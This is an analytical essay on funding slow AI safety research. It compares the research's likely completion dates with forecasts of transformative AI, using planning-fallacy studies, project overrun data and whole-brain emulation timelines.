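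The correlation could also be negative, if racing between AI developers brings the deadline forward and slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by Joe Carlsmith, in which technical safety research advances a "safety range" and AI research advances a "capability frontier". If developers race and the frontier moves twice as fast, safety researchers can use AI systems of any given level for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. The paper adds that competition pulls both people and AI labour away from safety work.

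A correlation of −0.5 raises the 15-year programme's chance of finishing in time from 18 to 22 percent on Greenblatt's forecast. It lowers the chance if AI arrives early, but the programme would usually have failed then anyway. It raises the chance if AI arrives late, when the programme has a realistic prospect of finishing in time.

These figures keep the medians fixed and change only the correlation between the two dates. If AI tools are expected to shorten the research, the programme's median should also come down, which could easily matter more than the correlation. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has observed enough comparable cases to estimate it.

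### Programmes that never succeed

Every lognormal curve eventually reaches 100 percent, so a funder who fits one to a programme's maturity date assumes that the programme will succeed sooner or later. Many long shots never succeed, so the chance of success has to be a separate factor, as in the basic formula, with M describing only the cases in which the programme works. If the 15-year programme has a 5 percent chance of ever working, its chance of working in time on Ord's forecast is 5 percent of 44 percent, or 2.2 percent.

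Programmes that are equally likely to finish by a given date can have different chances of finishing in time. Suppose two researchers each give a programme a 25 percent chance of finishing within 15 years. The first is sure that it will work but expects it to be slow, with a median of about 22 years. The second thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of ever working, but a median of 15 years if it does. On Ord's forecast, the first researcher's programme has a 34 percent chance of being in time and the second's has 22 percent, because the first is more likely to finish if the deadline is decades away. On Greenblatt's forecast, which gives such late deadlines little probability, the chances are 10 and 9 percent.

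The two researchers should also react differently if 15 years pass with no result. The first still expects success, but the second should lower the chance that the programme ever works from 50 percent to about 33 percent, because the lack of a result is some evidence that it can't be done. Anyone who accounts for the chance of failure by using a longer median would miss this, and would also overestimate how much a delay in AI development could help.

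### What one extra year is worth

Suppose that extra funding lets a programme mature one year sooner. This matters only when the programme would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than a year. In every other case it would still be late, or would have been in time anyway. The chance that a year makes the difference is approximately

gain from one year ≈ ∫ f(t) × g(t) dt

where f is the density of the programme's maturity date and g is the density of the deadline. For each date t, the product measures how likely it is that both events fall close to t. A one-year delay of the deadline has the same value as a one-year gain in the research, since both change the gap between them by a year. If the dates are correlated, the product gives way to the joint density of both events falling at t.

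A year would add about 2.1 percentage points to the 15-year programme's chance of finishing in time on both Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts. On Ord's, the chance rises from 44 to 46 percent, a small proportional improvement. On Greenblatt's, it rises from 18 to 20 percent, which raises the programme's value by about an eighth.

These gains must be multiplied by the programme's chance of success. If that chance is 5 percent, saving a year adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a timely result. With the toy case's payoff of 1,000 units, that increase is worth about one unit.

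The formula also implies that a year is worth least when the programme will almost certainly mature long before or long after the deadline. In both cases the two densities barely overlap, so their product is close to zero.

### Published models of the race

Metaculus users have directly forecast whether the control problem will be solved before "weak" AGI. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median answer of 1 percent and a mean of 4.5 percent. The control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*.

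A funder shouldn't use 1 percent as the chance that a slow programme finishes in time. That figure already allows for the possibility that nobody ever solves the problem. It also applies to the whole field, and a programme can be useful without solving the entire problem.

Researchers who model the race usually let the chance of a good outcome rise as research accumulates, rather than giving safety research a single finishing date. Cook and Corlouer's model, the closest to the calculation above, concerns a funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers. For each possible arrival date, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given the work done by then, and add up the results. They also apply a small yearly discount for other catastrophes that could make the work irrelevant.

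Apart from that discount, this is the same integral taken in a different order. If the chance of a good outcome at time t is the chance that a programme has matured by t, summing over possible deadlines gives the same answer as summing over possible maturity dates.

In the model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Early research achieves little, a middle stretch achieves a lot, and later gains shrink. With a guessed $4 billion available, the discounted chance of success was about 32 percent. It was 9 percent with a tenth of the money and 67 percent with ten times as much.

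The main result, that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, depends on about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook estimated them himself and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. In the model, timelines don't respond to spending, and safety research and AI capabilities don't affect each other. Cook and his coauthor list both as limitations, though they expect the second to matter little.

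They also account for research losing relevance as AI changes. They guess that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. Simply comparing M with T leaves this out, because it assumes a result stays useful once it has matured. This matters more for work tied to one kind of AI system than for a mathematical theory.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead uses a curve with diminishing returns, in which the chance of aligned AGI rises quickly at first and approaches certainty if research continues for long enough. A constant yearly chance of completion produces such a curve. Because the chance approaches certainty, the model excludes the possibility that nobody can solve alignment, which may make waiting look better than it is.

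*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) assumes that alignment research lowers risk at a constant rate. McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. Diminishing returns would slow the decline over time, while more researchers and a better idea of what the final AI system will look like would speed it up, and he assumed that these effects roughly cancel out. On this view, each year of delay lowers the risk by the same amount until the problem is solved, whereas in the race formula the value of a year depends on how much the two densities overlap.

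Some models treat the deadline as a choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if research makes the launch safer over time but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. He finds that the best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. An early launch is better at both extremes, because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if progress is fast and adds little safety if it is slow. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and including future generations could make the waits much longer.

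Bostrom also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. Like the marginal-year formula, Binder's rule depends on how much one more year would help, but it also accounts for the risks people face while they wait.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats finishing in time as a requirement. Its model covers the period between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the Automated Coder and TED-AI. A regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and limits how long development may take. In Gan's example, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and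 the work takes at least 17.2 months in total.

Development in the example can last up to 30 months: 18 at full speed, plus a delay that the regulator limits to 12 months so that a rival can't overtake. Safety research would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so it can finish in time only if it is at least 57 percent as productive as that. At half the assumed productivity, it would take 34 months and miss the deadline. Reaching 57 percent isn't enough by itself, because the company also needs computing power to develop the AI.

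In this model the deadline is fixed and only the speed of research is uncertain. The chance of finishing in time would be the probability that productivity is high enough to meet the deadline, but Gan doesn't give a figure for it. He notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and he takes the inputs for his example from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

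## How long do ambitious research programmes take compared with their plans?

The 15-year programme's median of 15 years was an assumption. A funder with a real proposal would usually get this number from the researchers proposing the work, because they know the most about it. But people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they remember that their earlier plans ran late.

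### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. They thought that people concentrate on the details of the project, such as its steps and their likely difficulties, and neglect how long similar projects took, even when they know little about the details.

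A schedule built from a project's details will usually be too short because many things can cause a delay, such as a late supplier, a strike or bad weather. If a project has ten steps, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. Planners often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that they rarely add enough because they start from the original date and stay too close to it.

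Buehler, Griffin and Ross later ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In one, they asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55 or 56. When they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 49 days on average, and about half of them still took longer than they had predicted. The average completion time excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

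The team then tried shorter and more familiar tasks, and the students were still too optimistic:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
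| Computer assignment, after linking it to past experience | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |

To find out why, the researchers had one group of students think aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for finishing the task, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects.

Before the computer assignment, some students described how close to the deadline they usually finished, but they still predicted too early a date. Students who also had to describe a plausible way they would finish this assignment at their usual time were not too optimistic on average. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, though, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who had no prompting.

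Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. In their last experiment, Buehler and his colleagues asked observers to predict when a student would finish, and the observers expected the work to take longer than it did. A funder who distrusts a researcher's schedule could also add too much time to it.

Psychologists have since found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning backward from the goal improves predictions. Most of these tasks are much shorter than a research programme, though, and data on multi-year projects come mainly from construction and software.

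### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to ask how long such projects usually last. The forecaster picks a group of comparable projects, called a reference class, and finds out how they turned out. The forecaster then moves the original estimate towards the average of the class, and moves it further if such estimates have been poor guides in the past. One way to write this is

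corrected estimate = class average + r × (original estimate − class average)

where r runs from 0, if the estimates are useless, to 1, if they are perfect. Suppose a researcher expects to need 15 years, similar programmes took 30 on average, and r is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 30 − 0.4 × 15, or 24 years. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the idea into reference-class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the British government adopted it in 2004 for large transport projects. The forecaster works out how far past projects overran and raises the new budget accordingly, adding more if the client wants more certainty. For a road, a client who accepts a 50 percent chance of going over budget should add 15 percent. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016)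 gives the average cost overruns in one large set of transport projects as 20 percent for roads, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 45 percent for rail.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. The median project cost what its planners had budgeted, but the average project cost 1.8 times its budget because a few overran enormously. Even that average hides how bad the worst cases were, since one small software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

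Overruns above twice the budget followed a power law. In the team's fit, the chance that a project exceeds a given multiple of its budget is proportional to that multiple raised to the power −1.3. About 41 percent of the projects that reach double their budget therefore go on to reach four times their budget, and about 41 percent of those reach eight times. Under a bell curve, each further doubling would be much less likely than the one before.

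Flyvbjerg's team thinks this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause faults in others. Whole-brain emulation may face the same problem, since researchers need recordings, maps and simulations that all work together.

These figures are for costs, but Flyvbjerg's team found that schedule overruns also followed a power law in the smaller set of projects with suitable records. They also cite Little's earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, which took twice as long as estimated on average. Little found that the ratio of actual to estimated time was lognormal, as in the formula for the 15-year programme.

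Large dams have the clearest record of planned and actual schedules. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found that eight in ten of a sample of 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007 finished late. The average dam took 44 percent longer than planned and the median dam 27 percent longer. Extreme delays were less common than extreme cost overruns, and delays and cost overruns were only weakly correlated (0.17 after adjusting for extreme values). A reference class of cost overruns may therefore be of little use for predicting delays.

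Planners didn't get better at this over the seven decades, though they had more and more finished dams to learn from.

Some kinds of project are much riskier than others. In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nuclear power plants take 65 percent longer than planned and cost more than double their budgets on average, while solar power overruns its budget by only 1 percent. These figures appear in a review by Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Across all types, 91.5 percent of projects went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

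The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Flyvbjerg and Gardner use the last estimate before the final decision to go ahead, and note that overruns measured from earlier plans could be several times larger. Other researchers measure differently, and Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) called for consistent definitions in a reply to critics. Most alignment programmes have only early hopes and no detailed, approved plan, so the overruns of dams and power plants are more likely to understate alignment delays than to exaggerate them.

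### Research programmes and their schedules

A few famous research programmes set dates that people can now check. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years. In April 2003, its leaders announced that they had finished, about two years early. Sequencing had become faster and cheaper, and the project had brought its target forward after a private company, Celera, started a competing effort in 1998.

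How long the project took also depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that scientists couldn't read with the methods of the time. Another group published the missing part in 2022. A complete sequence took more than 31 years, but biologists could use the incomplete one long before that.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is well behind its original schedule. When its member governments signed their agreement in 2006, they expected it to begin operating in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers proposed a new schedule with research starting in 2034, 28 years after the agreement instead of ten. The two milestones aren't identical, since the managers now plan to start with a more complete machine. The James Webb Space Telescope had a smaller delay, taking 19 years instead of 12, according to Flyvbjerg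 and Gardner.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's explanation for the difference between solar farms and nuclear plants also fits these cases. Solar farm workers install the same panel thousands of times and get faster with practice. A nuclear plant is nearly unique, and its builders can't run it for a while and then change the design. The genome scientists repeated similar operations across three billion letters of DNA, while ITER's engineers are building one machine that nobody has built before.

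Whole-brain emulation involves both kinds of work. Mapping brain tissue piece by piece is repetitive and should get faster with practice, but no one has turned a map into a working emulation of a mammal's brain.

Brain simulation has a discouraging record. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The European Union also funded his larger Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its aims and management in 2014, and its leaders then concentrated more on computing tools and data for other researchers. The project ended in 2023, as planned, without simulating a human brain.

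The Human Brain Project is hard to place in a reference class because it ended on schedule but did not reach its original goal. Programmes that quietly change their goals can appear to finish on time.

Machine-checked proof has a better record. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack spheres, but the referees couldn't fully check it. In 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to verify the proof by computer, and guessed it would take about 20 years of work. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, after 11 years. Several people worked in parallel, so the early finish doesn't mean he overestimated the labour.

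For seL4, a small operating-system kernel, effort is easier to compare than dates. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of code do what the specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, but nearly half of that went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years. Programmes that build on earlier work can be much faster than the first of their kind, and a forecaster who looked only at first attempts would miss this.

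### How long do mathematical problems stay open?

All these projects started with a plan, but theoretical alignment research may be more like trying to prove a conjecture, where nobody knows the steps in advance. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with almost no similar cases to learn from, but mathematics at least has a record of how long its problems stayed open.

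In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts describes a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and settled. The conjectures fit a half-life of 117 years, so about half were still open 117 years after being proposed. The analysis also includes unsettled conjectures, counting one that has been open for 80 years as having lasted at least 80 years.

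A half-life of 117 years means that about 0.6 percent of the open conjectures are resolved each year. About 8 percent would be resolved within 15 years and 16 percent within 30. If the deadline has a 6 percent chance of arriving each year, the race formula for two constant rates gives a new conjecture a chance of about 0.6 in 6.6, or 9 percent, of being resolved before the deadline.

On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is no closer to a solution than a new one. Someone who used the curve for an alignment problem would estimate the same time remaining no matter how many years of work had already gone into it.

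But the curve is a poor guide to the typical problem in alignment research. Bergal points out that people may remember conjectures because they were especially hard, which would make the estimated half-life too long. People may also be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make it too short. Many ordinary problems that mathematicians solved in weeks appear in no encyclopedia. The 117-year figure fits best if an alignment programme depends on one famously difficult theoretical question.

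### What alignment researchers have estimated

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, publishes an account of his research called "The Plan" almost every year. In the first, from December 2021, he gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time, although he thought AGI was probably only 10 to 15 years away, so he must have expected the research to take less time than that. At the end of 2024 he thought AGI could be about ten years away if AI needed another breakthrough, and much closer if it didn't. The later end of his forecast had hardly moved, so he had three fewer years to finish.

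In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. No one will find out whether four years would have been enough, and the team wouldn't appear in any database of finished projects.

These estimates may reflect the deadline more than the research. When OpenAI announced the team, it said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so a twenty-year plan would have made little sense. Similarly, in one of Buehler's experiments, students who had just written down a project's deadline made predictions that closely followed it (a correlation of 0.87), though they rarely mentioned it when thinking aloud.

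If researchers choose a programme's duration to fit the time available, a funder learns little by comparing it with the deadline. The programme will seem to have a reasonable chance of finishing in time under almost any timelines. Asking researchers how long the work would take if AI progress stopped tomorrow might give a more useful estimate.

Students usually finished before their deadlines even when they took longer than they had predicted. But their tasks were short, and they could work harder at the end. Alignment researchers don't know when their deadline is, and working harder in the last month wouldn't finish a programme that still needs ten years.

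### What the comparisons can show

Builders nearly always finish a dam or a power plant, because a half-built one is useless. Research programmes can run out of ideas as well as money, or turn into something else. Most of the data on overruns therefore come from projects that were finished. Flyvbjerg's IT data exclude terminated projects, and his team notes that including them would make the record worse.

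Leaving out unfinished programmes can make overruns look much smaller than they are. Suppose ten programmes each plan to take 10 years. Four finish after 15 years, and the other six are still going after 30. The finished programmes took 50% longer than planned, but most of the ten have taken at least three times as long.

If the six unfinished programmes can never work, the funder is right to estimate the duration from the four that finished, because the race formula accounts for failure separately. If the six would succeed after 40 years, leaving them out makes the estimate too short. Someone looking at an unfinished programme usually can't tell whether it would eventually succeed.

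The choice of reference class can also change the answer. Emulation could belong with the Human Genome Project because both are large biology programmes, or with the Blue Brain Project because both aim at a simulated brain. Kahneman and Tversky recognised that a broad class has more data but its members may have little in common with the project, while a narrow class may have too few cases to show how badly things can go.

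AI could make the whole record out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). On 1 August the company announced ten more mathematical advances by a then-unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta that AI is dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

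Problems like these probably no longer have a half-life of 117 years. But a new estimate would also have to count the problems that AI tried and failed to solve, and companies have less reason to announce those. Erdős left hundreds of problems, so a handful of solutions doesn't show how long the next problem will stay open.

AI speeds up some kinds of research more than others. A mathematical proof needs only reasoning and checking, and AI has already made machine-checked proofs quicker to write. Mapping a brain requires microscopes and tissue, and building ITER requires magnets. A forecaster could therefore shorten the time estimates for theoretical work and keep those for laboratory work closer to the historical record.

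### The 15-year programme if it runs late

Doubling the 15-year programme's median to 30 years cuts its chance of finishing in time from 44 to 27 percent on Ord's forecast, which is broad. On Greenblatt's shorter timelines the chance falls from 18 to 7 percent. The log-spread stays at 0.6. Other overruns from the record give a range of results:

| If the programme's schedule went like that of | Median duration | Chance of being in time (Ord) | Chance of being in time (Greenblatt) |
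|---|---|---|---|
| The Human Genome Project, 17% early | 12.5 years | 49% | 22% |
| A project exactly on schedule | 15 years | 44% | 18% |
| The median large dam, 27% late | 19 years | 38% | 13% |
| The students' theses, 64% late | 25 years | 32% | 9% |
| Little's software projects, 100% late | 30 years | 27% | 7% |
| ITER on its 2024 schedule, 180% late | 42 years | 20% | 4% |

The comparison is rough, because the figures for theses and software projects are average overruns and the formula uses a median. Doubling the planned time assumes a longer delay than dams have typically had, but a shorter one than ITER's. It's a reasonable guess for a programme that has never had a detailed plan, but we can't tell from the evidence whether the right factor is 1.5 or 3.

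If the programme takes twice as long as planned, it loses about three fifths of its value on Greenblatt's forecast and about two fifths on Ord's. A short project loses less from the same mistake, as in the toy case. If a project with a median of two years takes four, its chance of arriving in time falls from 88 to 77 percent on Ord's forecast and from 76 to 56 percent on Greenblatt's. Even if researchers on long and short projects are equally optimistic, a funder who takes their schedules at face value will favour the long ones too much.

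The size of the overrun is also uncertain, and a funder could allow for that by using a wider spread. If the median is 30 years and the log-spread rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the chance of arriving in time is 29 percent on Ord's forecast and 11 percent on Greenblatt's. Both are higher than with the narrower spread, because more uncertainty improves the odds for a programme that will probably be late.

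That improvement depends on the extra uncertainty making early finishes more likely as well as late ones. In the IT data the extreme cases were mostly overruns, and a longer tail of delays wouldn't help a programme. It wouldn't hurt much either, since a programme that misses the deadline by ten years loses little more by missing it by thirty.

A funder should apply the correction only once. If the researchers have already raised their estimate from 8 years to 15 after looking at similar programmes, doubling it again would count the same delays twice. On Greenblatt's forecast, that mistake would cut the programme's estimated value by more than half, so it's worth asking how the researchers arrived at 15 years.

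## Could whole-brain emulation be ready before transformative AI?

Whole-brain emulation is one of the few slow research programmes with published estimates of when it might succeed. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the field, thinks a convincing model of a human brain could run on a computer by the late 2040s if things go well. Most of the forecasts above put transformative AI, or something close to it, earlier than that. Emulation could still matter if transformative AI comes late, or if AI finishes the work on emulation quickly enough.

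### From a brain to a working copy

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. To make one, neuroscientists preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons.

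The map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, so researchers also have to record activity in living brains. They can implant electrodes or engineer neurons to glow when active. To get both the map and the recordings from the same animal, they have to record first, because mapping destroys the brain.

The next step is to work out the rules the neurons follow. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong user djbinder separates these rules by timescale. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, which is how a brain learns. Most existing models leave out these slower changes, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories.

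Researchers want to watch the same synapses for days, but the microscopes that show them in enough detail work only on dead tissue. Errors in the learning rules could also be serious. Antidepressants and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, and djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble a person after long exposure to drugs.

Finally, researchers run the model and compare its behaviour with the real animal's.

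More money can shorten only some of this work. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. A three-month scan would need four times as many. More microscopes would not shorten the chemical preparation, which takes several weeks. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches, one to derive the learning rules and another to check them.

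Researchers would want to emulate a mouse before risking a human brain. If they found out after the scan that they had missed an important protein, they couldn't scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

### Why nobody has emulated a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986, but they still lack the data to set each neuron's parameters in an emulation. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, partly because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second while it crawls. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026).

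Wiring alone doesn't determine the parameters either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and tracked the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their synapses.

Progress varies a great deal between animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once | Best models |
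|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Crawls realistically but can't learn |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that match some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Small regions |
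| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of real speed |

Zanichelli and colleagues call a recording or model "whole-brain" if it covers at least 90 percent of the neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web edition of the report, uses 95 percent. Nobody has yet met either standard in a recording of individual neurons, even in a worm.

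Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, so proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that a billion dollars would cover a mouse brain if mapping cost $10 per neuron, but a human brain only if it cost one cent per neuron.

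From 1986 to 2025, the cost per neuron halved about every five years. At that pace, the mouse target would be about 35 years away and the human one nearly 90. But the pace may be changing. Google Research's neuron-tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would cut the cost per neuron from $1,000 to about $12 if the whole saving carried over. Even then, at the old pace it would take about another 35 years to bring the cost of a human map down to ten billion dollars.

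### The dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

Schons expects an accurate model of a fruit fly or zebrafish larva in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a first convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and if that succeeds too, a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. He writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. That would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the end of the century.

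Schons's human budget also assumes that prices keep falling. He extrapolates that at today's prices the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. Experts' cost estimates have already fallen a long way, however. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now sees a path to mapping one in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions.

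In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. Its researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, so this is more a restatement than independent support. A test of the near end of the schedule is close, because the team mapping the wiring of a zebrafish larva whose brain activity it had already recorded expected to finish in 2026.

The field's longer record is less encouraging for the human brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical and the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists can now collect recordings about a hundred times faster than they could then. Microscopes can now follow a million mouse neurons at 20 images a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates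 that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17 trillion.

If recording capacity kept growing a hundredfold every 17 years, it would take about 24 years to reach a whole mouse brain and about 50 to reach a human one. Physical limits may stop the trend first, since light doesn't penetrate far into tissue. Neuroscientists therefore hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, so that they can skip most of the recording in large brains. Schons calls this approach speculative.

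Sandberg's median estimate for the arrival of whole-brain emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online question-and-answer page. That is later than Schons's optimistic date but well inside his error bars.

If the median arrival date for emulation is 2048, the lognormal formula with the same log-spread of 0.6 gives emulation a 34 percent chance of arriving before transformative AI on Ord's forecast and 11 percent on Greenblatt's. With a median of 2068, the chances fall to 20 and 4 percent. All four figures assume that emulation eventually succeeds, and both AI forecasts predate the November jump.

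Even these figures are optimistic for emulation as a safety measure. Schons writes that the first models will probably combine data from many brains, so they'll represent a generic human and not a particular person with memories and a personality. Copying a trusted adviser would take longer.

### Could AI finish the job?

If emulation won't beat AI, perhaps AI could complete it soon afterwards. djbinder thinks this would still take about a year or more, even if AGI arrived tomorrow, because AI can speed up the thinking but not the growing, slicing and staining:

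| Step after AGI | Time |
|---|---|
| Derive and check the learning rules | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

The steps take 7 to 20 months if done strictly one after another. djbinder's very optimistic estimate is about six months, assuming around $10 billion of equipment and no failed attempts, but djbinder thinks more than a year is realistic. Schons agrees that AI won't compress the whole schedule, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many are limited by the speed of chemical and physical processes.

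Even with a year's delay, an emulation could arrive in time if the point of no return came four years after AGI. But djbinder doubts that anyone would want an emulation after AGI, because other AI systems would be cheaper and better at nearly everything.

One emulation would need the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $40,000 an hour. It would run at most about five times as fast as a person, so an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional charges about $200 an hour.

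The remaining uses specifically need a human mind. Backers have suggested copying trusted people to oversee AI, gradually enhancing an emulation into an aligned superintelligence, or studying one as a working example of human values. djbinder finds all three weak because living people are available to oversee AI and explain their values, and enhancing a mind could change its character in ways nobody could follow.

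djbinder used Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and says that the ideas are their own but that Claude mostly wrote the appendices. The chip estimate comes from one of these. Schons gives the same figure of 20,000 chips for a human-scale simulation, though both draw on the data behind the 2025 report.

### Where 0.3 basis points comes from

djbinder concludes that emulation could reduce risk only if governments agreed to a global moratorium on more advanced AI, which would give emulation time to catch up. Funding now would help if it made emulations ready slightly sooner and the moratorium happened to collapse in exactly that interval. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

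benefit = chance that emulations are useful × chance of a moratorium × extra chance of being in time × risk removed

djbinder puts the chance that emulations are useful at 10 percent, and the chance that the world could agree on a moratorium, if they are, at another 10 percent. A timely emulation would then lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this means 10 percentage points.

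The remaining number, the extra chance of being in time, is harder to estimate. djbinder guesses that a $100 million investment would shorten the twelve months needed to build emulations after AGI by about 0.3 months. If AGI is five years away, for instance, the field's earlier work might save one month, and the new money would pay for 30 percent of that work. If AGI is 20 years away, the field might save three months, but the investment would be only 3 percent of the total.

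Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that it collapses in the short interval Δ that the funding saves, after lasting nearly the whole building time T, is approximately

extra chance of being in time ≈ Δ × h × e^(−hT)

A very stable moratorium would last long enough anyway, and a very fragile one would collapse before emulations were ready. The money helps most when h is 1/T, meaning the moratorium lasts 12 months on average. The formula then gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. djbinder lowers this to 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be so favorable.

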